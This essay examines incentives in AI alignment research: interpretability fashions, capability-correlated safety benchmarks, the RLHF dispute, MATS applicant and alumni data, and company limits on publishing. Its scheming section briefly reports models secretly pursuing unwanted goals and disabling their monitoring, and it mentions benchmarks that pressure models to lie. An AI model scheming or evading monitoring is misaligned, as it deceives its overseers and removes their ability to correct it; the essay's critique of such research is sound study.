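The best test of these criticisms was a technique called the sparse autoencoder. Single neurons in a model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept. After Anthropic reported promising results in 2023, many others took up the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven pieces of follow-up work from 2024 alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability in this hopeful period.

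In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of the method with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts to detect whether a user wanted to do harm, then tested them on other datasets containing harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked dangerous.

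The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues therefore gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and suspected that the field had over-invested in them. Their judgment is more credible because several of them had built such tools. They still found the technique useful for exploration. For instance, they had used it to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. Removing those differences may have contributed to the linear probes' better results.

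Later that year, the Google DeepMind team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now recommends trying the simplest method first and checking progress on a measurable task, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research at Anthropic in which a simple way of altering a model's internal activity beat complex methods.

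A topic's rapid growth does not prove that it is a fashion. A promising technique may deserve a large investment before anyone knows whether it works, particularly if success would help with many other problems. It is more useful to ask three things about the growth:

- Did people compare the technique with simple alternatives early on?
- Did interest fall when the results were poor, whoever reported them?
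- Did researchers change what they did, or only what they called it?

Work on sparse autoencoders seems to have followed both fashion and evidence. Much of the investment came before a fair comparison with simple methods, which looks like fashion, but the retreat followed measurements, and other groups had found similar problems. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* treats DeepMind's announcement as the turning point, so the team's status may have made people take the negative results more seriously. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive called for more work on interpretability. In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing fast. Both were supporting interpretability in general rather than this one technique, so the field did not simply abandon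 interpretability when a famous team changed course.

DeepMind's remedy could also direct people towards problems that are easy to study. Researchers can measure how well a method detects harmful requests because they already know which requests are harmful. They have no such labels for a form of deception that nobody has discovered. Marks would see measurable tasks as protection against fads, while Wentworth would worry that they exclude the most important problems, and both could be right about different projects.

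### When safety tests measure capability

Safety researchers can also gain credit for progress that would have happened anyway. To study this problem in *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in those scores. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

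The calculation is simple. Suppose general capability ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a safety test ranks the same models 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Two models are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order.

Scores on several well-known safety tests correlated with capability at around 0.8. These tests included TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which measures moral judgement. A company could have improved its score on either by building a more capable model, without any safety research. A test of knowledge useful for making weapons had a correlation of around −0.9, because more capable models knew more that could help an attacker.

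A high correlation with capability makes a rising score on a safety test weak evidence that safety research contributed. The test can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer factual mistakes may be safer, and the correlation does not prove that a particular safety method did nothing. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report these correlations and to concentrate on safety problems that greater capability does not solve.

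A group that included Ren and Hendrycks followed this advice with the MASK benchmark in 2025. The benchmark first establishes what a model appears to believe, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An older test that mixed accuracy with honesty could have scored them as more honest just because they were more accurate.

These figures are for models that are now old, so the correlations may have changed. The method is still useful for checking whether a safety score adds information beyond a capability score.

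### The dispute over training from human feedback

RLHF is the most disputed case of safety work that also made AI more capable. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and others at OpenAI hoped this would be a step towards supervising systems that people cannot easily check.

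In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that little in the resulting papers differs from what a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done. The work led to InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions better than its predecessor. OpenAI also built WebGPT, which could search the internet, and one of its leaders argued that looking things up would make models more honest. Some safety researchers joined the project for reasons like this. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success then brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

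Christiano replies that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT. He thinks the effect would have been much the same if OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate good conversations. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have hidden what models could do, so progress would have been slower at first and then more sudden.

Ngo answers with OpenAI's report that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. He believes the larger model had already been trained to imitate good examples, in which case RLHF added a great deal. But Ngo added the mention of that training to OpenAI's sentence himself. If the comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, it does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also told him that InstructGPT may have adapted to the tastes of the people who judged it. Ngo has some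 support from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said of the company's early chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Christiano's argument about sudden progress is weaker. Ngo points out that people can defend speeding up almost any part of AI development by assuming that something else will slow it later. Even Marks, who thinks RLHF was the right first step, found Christiano's argument poor in retrospect. However, Marks believes that current models could cause much more havoc than they do, and that this is partly due to earlier safety work. Ngo attributes more of the limited havoc to luck.

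RLHF's overall effect remains uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He mainly objects that people who had promised to advance safety faster than capabilities seem to have done the opposite, and that their colleagues rarely challenged them. He admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and suspects that similar motives made others too ready to believe convenient arguments.

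His evidence for motives is mostly his own recollection and his reading of other people's choices. Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, so Christiano did not accept every argument for faster progress. But RLHF could earn a researcher credit from safety colleagues, conference reviewers and employers at the same time, and a researcher who doubted its value for safety would have had little to gain by saying so.

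### Scheming research and the apes

A topic can also gain standing through striking stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want.

Those experiments produced memorable anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some researchers took this as a new phrase, but Washoe may just have named two things she saw. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that he mostly imitated his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar risks in scheming research: too much reliance on anecdotes, too little theory, and a readiness to describe models as if they had human intentions. They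 want clearer hypotheses and proper control conditions. For example, researchers who find that a model disables its monitoring when told to pursue a goal at all costs should also test what it does without that instruction.

Defenders of scheming research can reply that models are much easier to study than apes, since researchers can run the same test thousands of times and change one sentence of the instructions. A model that disables its monitoring may also be dangerous whether or not it has anything like an intention. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they do not justify omitting a control. Wentworth complained that researchers had chosen an unimportant problem, whereas Summerfield and colleagues feared that the importance of scheming had made people accept weak evidence.

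### What topic maps can test

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected papers and forum posts and used software to group them by content. They found five broad areas: the alignment of agents, the alignment of AI tools, theoretical foundations, human values and governance. The field was growing quickly and several areas were developing in parallel, so at that stage it had not converged on one fashionable topic.

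Later figures fit Wentworth's account better. By 2025, agent foundations had shrunk to a tiny share of safety papers. In McAleese's count of organisations, interpretability and language model safety are among the largest technical areas. But capable language models became widely available in the same years, so researchers who did not care about recognition might also have turned to them because they could now run experiments on the kind of system that worried them.

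Topic maps can mislead when labels change. If a professor who has studied the internals of language models since 2016 starts calling this work "mechanistic", a search for that word will show growth even though the research has not changed. Grouping papers by their full content only reduces this problem, since two communities may describe the same method in different terms.

If Wentworth's selection argument is right, people who start on hard theoretical problems should leave the field, or change topic, more often than equally able people who start on benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Kirchner and colleagues released their dataset, so someone could follow its authors through their later work. A difference in departure rates would support the claim that the field keeps people who have something to show. It would not show whether the abandoned problems were more important, because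 no map of papers measures importance.

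## Which people and roles the field attracts

Rewards affect who joins a field as well as what its members study. Alignment has more status than it once did, so more people apply to work on it. Counting applications is much easier than finding out whether the newcomers care less about preventing harm.

### Growth in applications

The most detailed figures come from MATS, whose fellows usually spend about three months doing research with a mentor. In summer 2022, its first round with open applications, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gave these rates in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders*.

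MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications and the applicants' level of education:

| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
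| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

Applications nearly doubled between the summers of 2024 and 2026. They probably grew faster before that, since Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold rise over three years. Kidd's estimate of 1.8 times a year would give only a sixfold rise over the same period, so the two figures may count different things, such as started and completed applications.

The number of interested people has probably grown more slowly than the number of applications, because MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply. Some people also do more than one programme. A researcher who looked up 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships found that 21.5% had done so.

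The share of applicants with a doctoral education rose until winter 2026, so the extra applicants were not less qualified on paper. The sudden fall to 8% may come from a change in the application form, since a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants are not in any education category.

MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026, equal to 5.7% of completed applications, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* A language model screened out about a tenth of applicants and helped score the rest. Together these steps cut the pool to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of these applicants as people they might want to work with.

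Applicants could choose more than one track, and about three-quarters chose empirical research while 31% chose theory. Theoretical work therefore interests more newcomers than its small share of recent papers might suggest, although the theory track covers more than agent foundations.

### Where alumni go

According to MATS, 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Its earlier figure, for people who finished before 2025, was 80%. The difference could mean that alumni are leaving the field, or only that recent ones have had less time to find a job. MATS published both figures to attract applicants, and nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

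Kidd estimated that 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies and that about 2% work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. The 22% includes people at start-ups, so frontier companies probably employ less than a quarter of alumni.

The number of alumni working on capabilities depends on what counts as capabilities work. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni said they worked on capabilities. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but the third was helping start-ups that aim to improve safety. A MATS staff member has also said that alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If three-quarters of alumni work on safety, about 9% would work on capabilities, far more than 2%. Jobs outside frontier companies might explain the gap. The researcher who studied nine fellowships estimated that 4.5% of alumni,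 or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside explicit safety teams, but he made some of these judgements quickly and by eye.

Some people argue that training programmes do good even if many of their graduates go into capabilities research. One forum user imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is that AI advances too quickly, 500 more capabilities researchers could do harm even though the ratio improves.

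A person who recruited for MIRI at workshops between 2018 and 2020 said his clearest effect on anyone was getting a participant who had seemed indifferent to AI safety interested in it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

### The fear of dilution

Members of the field have long disagreed about whether prestige attracts the wrong people. In a LessWrong discussion of Andrew Critch's advice on taking AI risk seriously, one user wanted the AI safety community to reward good work with status among its own members. The user was more worried that large amounts of money, or status in the wider world, could attract people who did not know how to contribute and who would benefit from confusing others about what good work was. Such people might, for example,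 stretch "AI safety" to cover fixing self-driving cars, because that is easier than making the alignment problem itself prestigious.

Another user replied that people with different goals have often worked together successfully for pay. He thought alignment research was unusually easy to evaluate in detail, compared with the work of a builder or programmer. A third pointed out that AI research had become very prestigious and only sped up, even if some newcomers mainly wanted status or money.

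Success is easier to verify in AI research than in alignment research, so the comparison between them is not very reassuring. Alignment researchers can check a mathematical proof in detail and may still not know whether the theorem will make a real system safer.

The harm from extra applicants also depends on how well a programme selects among them. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 200 applicants, half of whom care mainly about preventing harm. If its selection test passes 80% of these committed applicants and 20% of the others, it fills its places with 80 committed people and 20 others.

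Some years later, 2,000 people apply, of whom 300 are committed. This time, 240 committed people and 340 others pass the same test. If the programme still has 100 places and fills them at random from those who passed, only about 41 will go to committed people. If it expands to take everyone who passed, it will train three times as many committed people as before, but they will be a minority.

The programme could add a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. This would leave 192 committed people and 68 others, returning the committed share to 74%. But the selectors would have more work, and they would turn away another 48 committed applicants. Adding a test would also help less if applicants learned to say what the selectors wanted to hear.

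Kidd thinks programmes can keep their standards high, and that a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher were less able. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that people who want to get in will try to defeat the selection process, making every sign of quality less reliable. Kidd said he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards, and cited the falling admission rate. Habryka answered that the falling rate did not reassure him, because his theory also predicts many more applicants for each place.

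### What the MATS data can test

Habryka also thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts. He said about half of them could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence by the end of the programme. Kidd disagreed and said fellows' technical ability had risen steadily.

In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen considered Habryka's claim partly true. He had been a fellow in the fourth and eighth cohorts. In the eighth, he met people who seemed never to have thought much about the danger, although he believed most were very concerned. But he recalled that people strongly focused on existential risk had been the exception in both cohorts, so the change may be smaller than Habryka believed. He guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The fourth cohort had more people who impressed him, but also more who were very incompetent.

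MATS (2026) later compared mentors' ratings of fellows in four successive cohorts. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, which is not evidence of a steady rise or fall. But the ratings are a poor test of how well fellows understand the risks. Kidd accepted that mentors increasingly value the ability to run experiments over knowledge of the arguments about AI risk. He saw this as good, while Habryka thought it reflected what large companies look for when hiring.

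MATS also tried to measure whether applicants shared its concerns. In summer 2026 it asked them to rank several risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors wanted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors wanted had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant they did not want about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

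Mentors therefore tend to choose people who share the programme's view of the risks. But an applicant could learn the expected answer without caring about it. MATS has also published these scores for only one cohort, so the data cannot show whether applicants have changed. Simply listing more kinds of safety experience, such as courses and research programmes, hardly improved an applicant's chances, so someone who collects such experience to look committed would gain little.

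The best evidence that fellows care less than they used to is still the impressions of people who have met them. Even if those impressions are right, prestige may not be the cause. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had worried about AI for years and been waiting for such a programme. Once most of them had taken part, later cohorts would include more newcomers to the subject, regardless of its status.

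### Impressive applicants

Kabir Kumar made the related charge that programmes favour recruits who look good over those likely to help solve alignment. He later decided that this was probably less common than he had thought. He said that organisations do take unusual people without impressive records but do not boast about them enough, so others get the wrong idea of whom they accept.

Coding test results give some support to his original charge. According to MATS, applicants in three cohorts were considerably more likely to get in if they had higher scores, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because most people with low scores were not admitted, which makes a relationship harder to detect. MATS's analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. The weak relationship also undermines Kidd's use of rising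 scores on this test as evidence that fellows were improving.

A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants to the programme more than any other kind of reference, but was only modestly related to how well they later did. This favours people who already have contacts in the field. Even careful selectors will often misjudge applicants' research ability, because everything in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

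### The lower standing of founders and organisers

Kidd argues that researchers in AI safety have higher status than people who start organisations or train others, as well as better pay and easier access to advisers and good offices. As a result, he says, able people choose research when they could do more good by founding an organisation. He traces this to the academics and individual technologists who shaped the early community, and to grantmakers who discouraged new organisations from growing quickly.

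An organiser's work is harder to credit than a researcher's. Someone who gives up research to run a training programme isn't named on the papers its trainees publish, and nobody can tell whether the trainees would have written them without the organiser. Even MATS advertises itself partly through its fellows' research, with more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations.

Kidd's main figures are yearly growth rates at MATS:

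| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Applications from mentors | 2.2 times |
| Applications from fellows | 1.8 times |
| Researchers placed in the field | 1.25 times |

He wants the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years. At 25% growth a year, it would become only about six times larger, while tenfold growth would require about 33% a year. The figures support his view that more people want to enter than programmes can place. They do not establish that the low status of founders is the reason, since a shortage of money, jobs or sufficiently good applicants would produce the same pattern.

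Kidd acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since he is a founder and organiser himself. He also described the post, which he wrote with ChatGPT, as a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. He answered three objections:

- The field may lack enough good ideas to employ more people. He replied that many research programmes could use them, and that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to try more new ones.
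- Rapid growth may dilute the field, which he thought stricter selection could prevent.
- Great founders may succeed without help. Kidd said that the start-up programme Y Combinator had helped many companies, and that he might not have made the contacts MATS needed to grow without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22.

One of his readers, Neel Nanda, said that founding an organisation already brings high status if it seems to be going well. He thought founding one was very hard to do well without experience in the field, and did not want to encourage junior people to try. Another reader noted that the best-known founders linked to AI safety started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, and that they have high status.

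A third reader was concerned about what ambitious founders would build. An ordinary start-up fails if customers do not want its product. An AI safety nonprofit depends more on local prestige and the support of funders and AI companies, so a founder who wants to grow quickly will tend to do what earns these. Raising the status of founders could make this worse by attracting people who care more about running something large than about what it does. The reader was more optimistic about researchers who start an organisation because they see work that nobody else is doing.

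Most of the founders Kidd names as successful also do research, which he presents as a sign of the problem. This suggests that founders of research groups have considerable standing, and that the low status he describes mainly affects organisers who publish little. The head of Redwood Research agreed that people undervalue organising work and thought this made it hard for MATS to hire. Another organiser knew several capable people who had left the community partly because of how it treated operations staff. He thought it unfair that people expect organisers to ignore status out of commitment while praising researchers who may simply enjoy their topic.

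These are opinions and anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured the status of different roles. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, so low status has not stopped everyone. Kidd says he encouraged them only by giving a short talk in each programme and offering to meet anyone interested.

### Programmes built around researchers

If organisers are scarce, one reason may be the training available. A graduate of a selective fellowship for school students complained that almost every entry programme in AI safety is for researchers, even though most people agree that research is not the field's most neglected career. After the fellowship, he applied for others for six months without success.

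*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, partly supports him. It finds plenty of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior people to guide them, for example as research managers. The routes into policy work are less developed.

The shortage of mentors is harder to reconcile with MATS's own experience. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Many of those it rejected may have lacked experience, or MATS may not have had room for them. If it lacked room, the field could train more researchers without finding more mentors, but it would need more people to run programmes, as Kidd argues.

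MATS has since responded to both problems by introducing a track for founders and organisers in 2026 and planning three cohorts a year instead of two. If Kidd is right that able people avoid founding and organising roles because of their low status, the new track may attract weaker applicants than research does.

### Motives, pay and standing

There seems to be no published survey of how much alignment researchers care about recognition, pay or preventing harm. The nearest substitute is a 2025 MATS survey that 123 alumni chose to answer. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. These are career benefits, but people who joined only to prevent harm would also need a job and might give the same answers.

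People in the field rarely admit directly that status influences them. The head of Redwood Research wrote that he was more motivated to do original intellectual work than was best for his organisation. He also thought that status and social pressure in the AI safety community probably led him to make worse decisions. He has a secure position, so newcomers who depend on others for their next job may feel more pressure and have less reason to admit it.

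Money alone is unlikely to explain the growth in applications to MATS. Fellows in autumn 2026 received $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, far less than frontier AI companies pay experienced technical staff. The programme can lead to a better-paid job at one of those companies, and Lermen suspected that some people apply for this reason. He suggested that MATS's website should say bluntly that AI could kill everyone, to put off applicants who only want MATS on their CV.

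Habryka pointed out that machine learning jobs at large companies are among both the best paid and the most prestigious in the world, although people often describe the companies as offering money and the rest of the field as offering respect. It is therefore hard to infer a person's motives from their decision to take one of these jobs. Nonprofit researchers may still get more respect from people who distrust the companies, while nonprofit organisers may have to give up both pay and standing.

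Choices between a better-paid job and a more respected one would be more informative. A programme could ask its graduates to rank employers by reputation, then record all the offers they receive and how much salary they give up for a more respected post. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or evidence from 2026 on how company shares affect researchers' choices. Shares could matter a great deal, because employees whose savings depend on a company's success have a reason to stay even after losing respect for its work. Some researchers also care about permission to publish, which a high salary does not guarantee.

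## Company limits on publishing and speaking

Economists can treat permission to publish as part of a researcher's pay. If researchers value it, an employer that lets them publish can offer lower salaries than one that doesn't. Frontier AI companies limit what their staff may say in public, sometimes after they leave. These limits affect everyone who works on alignment, because outsiders often cannot study the most capable models closely and depend on what company researchers tell them.

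### What permission to publish is worth

Comparing salaries at different employers is a poor way to measure the value of publishing. A company that allows it might pay a brilliant biologist $80,000, while a company that forbids it pays an average one $75,000. Publishing would then seem to go with higher pay, even if the brilliant biologist could have earned $100,000 by giving it up.

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by surveying biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers made to each person. The study, published in a journal in 2004, covered 66 biologists with 166 offers of research jobs. The 123 offers with usable salary data averaged just over $60,000.

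Across all the offers, salaries hardly differed between jobs that allowed publishing and jobs that did not. But among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed it paid about 24% less (an estimated difference of −0.27 in the natural logarithm of salary).

Suppose a biologist has an offer of $60,000 a year from a company that would let her publish. By Stern's estimate, a similar company that forbade publishing would offer about $78,600. If she takes the lower offer, she gives up about $18,600 a year, or $9,300 per paper if she publishes two papers a year. She may earn some of it back later if the papers help her find a better job.

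The estimate is less reliable than it looks because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, leaving only about a dozen that did not. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. A related result gives the estimate some support. Outside universities, jobs that rewarded publishing most strongly paid about 20% less than jobs that rewarded it least.

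The discount also varies widely from person to person. *The Price of Silence*, an early account of research by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, describes a survey that asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing rules. Many wanted extra pay to give up publishing, but a significant share cared little about it, and some seemed to see it as a burden. More able scientists tended to want a larger premium. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) extended the work to more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, some of whom were unwilling to give up publishing.

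These differences affect how much secrecy costs an employer. For example, of five equally able candidates, two might give up publishing for no extra pay, one might want an extra $10,000 a year, one might want $30,000, and one might refuse at any price. A company that needs two people can hire the first two at no extra cost. A company that needs four and pays everyone the same must offer each an extra $30,000, or $120,000 a year in total. If the abler candidates are instead the ones who want more, the smaller company still saves money but gets weaker researchers.

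People also want to publish for different reasons. Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts lower pay for the sake of a future career may later demand a higher salary or leave. Someone who only wants to add to public knowledge has less reason to do either.

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with AI researchers. Frontier companies also offer computing power and company shares, so their higher pay does not show how much extra researchers would require to accept limits on publishing and speaking. The surveys of doctoral candidates relied on hypothetical jobs, and people may overstate what they would give up when no money is at stake.

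### How companies review papers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main findings. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months before release.

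Suppose Hanna takes a job at a company with these rules and finishes a paper on March 1. Without review or an embargo, she could post a preprint that day and submit the paper to NeurIPS in May. If approval takes a month and a six-month embargo follows, she can't post it until October 1 and misses that year's NeurIPS. She could submit to another conference before the next NeurIPS, but competitors will have had seven months to publish the same result first.

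Three former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. The reluctance to publish unflattering results about Gemini is a particular problem for safety researchers, because much of their work is finding faults in models. A paper on how often Gemini deceives its users might be hard to publish even if it contained nothing a competitor's engineers could use.

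A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right, and that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

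He also said that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get through review. An invented example shows why they might. Suppose Hanna can study either how much a model helps doctors or how often it deceives them, and each project has a 60% chance of producing a paper. If she expects reviewers to approve 90% of papers about benefits and 40% of papers about deception, she has a 54% chance of publishing on benefits and a 24% chance of publishing on deception. The deception paper would have to bring her more than twice as much credit to be the better choice.

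If she and her colleagues all choose the study of benefits, reviewers will have no paper about deception to block. A count of rejected papers would therefore understate the effect of review, perhaps badly. The former employee's account is the main evidence that this happens at OpenAI, and one person's account is not enough to establish how common it is.

Companies have understandable reasons for reviewing papers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and others used it to build products that compete with Google's. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times they could not imagine the company publishing such a paper now. DeepMind defended its rules by saying it remained committed to AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain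 AI edge* (2025). A company may also hold back a result because it could help someone build dangerous AI.

Publishing has commercial benefits too. Stern notes that companies whose scientists take part in open research may learn of new discoveries earlier, and Sauermann and Roach doubt that a company can recruit top scientists without letting them publish. A company that restricts publishing too heavily may therefore lose some of the people whose discoveries it wants to protect.

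### Whether publishing limits drive researchers away

DeepMind seems a good place to look for such a loss because it built its reputation on public research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about two to one.

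Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. The figures cover all research and advanced engineering, not just safety. Zeki may have missed employees who have little public information online.

The ratio of hires to departures can fall because more people leave or because the company hires fewer. A company that hires 120 people while ten leave has a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio falls to 2 to 1 if 60 people leave instead, or if ten leave and the company hires only 20. Nolan gives only the ratios, without the numbers of hires and departures, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the fall.

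The same problem affects comparisons with competitors, because a company that doubles its staff must hire many people for each one it loses. The table uses Zeki's average growth rates to calculate what each company's ratio would be if 10% of its staff left every year:

| Company | Average yearly growth | Ratio if 10% leave each year | Ratio Zeki reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 to 1 | about 2 to 1 (third quarter of 2026) |
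| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 to 1 | 22 to 1 (2025) |

DeepMind, for example, must hire enough people to grow by 27% and replace the 10% who leave, or 3.7 hires for every departure. Growth alone would put the three companies in the same order as Zeki's figures. But the reported gap between DeepMind and Anthropic is wider than it would produce in this example, so people may also be more likely to leave DeepMind than Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years.

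Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that DeepMind's decline coincided with its stricter publishing rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. One former DeepMind engineer's complaint was about the kind of work as well as publishing. The engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products.

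Current and former staff gave Nolan several other explanations:

- Meta and Microsoft were making large cash offers.
- OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public, which might become very valuable.
- Morale had fallen, partly because staff were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race.
- DeepMind had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, leaving less room for open-ended research.

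Some well-known researchers also left to start companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded one that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Funding on this scale could persuade a researcher to leave even if DeepMind approved every paper.

Timing alone cannot separate these causes, because they all became stronger in the same few years. The published ratios also cover only 2023 and 2026, so they don't show when most of the fall happened. If it came before the stricter publishing rules, the rules cannot have caused it. If it came afterwards, the rules might have caused it, but so might the cash offers.

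Where researchers went after leaving DeepMind casts some doubt on whether limits on publishing were the main reason they left. In the year before August 2026, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least one of these companies also reviews papers heavily. One might expect the people who cared most about publishing to choose universities, although they might accept another company's limits for better pay or more interesting work.

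Zeki's breakdown by specialism fits the publishing explanation a little better. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. The company gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. The six-month embargo applies to generative AI, so it should affect language model researchers most. But competitors also want these researchers most, so their recruiting could also explain the pattern.

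A better test would compare language model researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues in the same field whose papers did not, since both groups would attract similar outside offers. If the first group became more likely to leave than the second after the rules changed, publishing limits would be a plausible cause. DeepMind could run this test with its own records, but outsiders would struggle to.

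Some people cite publishing limits as a reason for leaving a company. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI, resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's reviews had made it hard for him to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted more independence and more time for questions that affected the whole industry.

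Brundage worked on policy, where a company has more reason to worry about appearing to endorse an employee's opinions. A researcher who tests training methods might meet fewer objections on those grounds and more about helping competitors. Brundage's case shows that publishing limits can matter in a senior person's decision to leave, but not how many others accept the limits and stay.

### Promises not to criticise an employer

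Companies review papers and official posts, but employees may also want to warn the public without permission. A confidentiality term in their contract can stop them from revealing private information, such as an unpublished test result, and a non-disparagement term can stop them from criticizing the company, even if they reveal nothing secret.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company said it would not take back earned shares and released most former employees from the promise.

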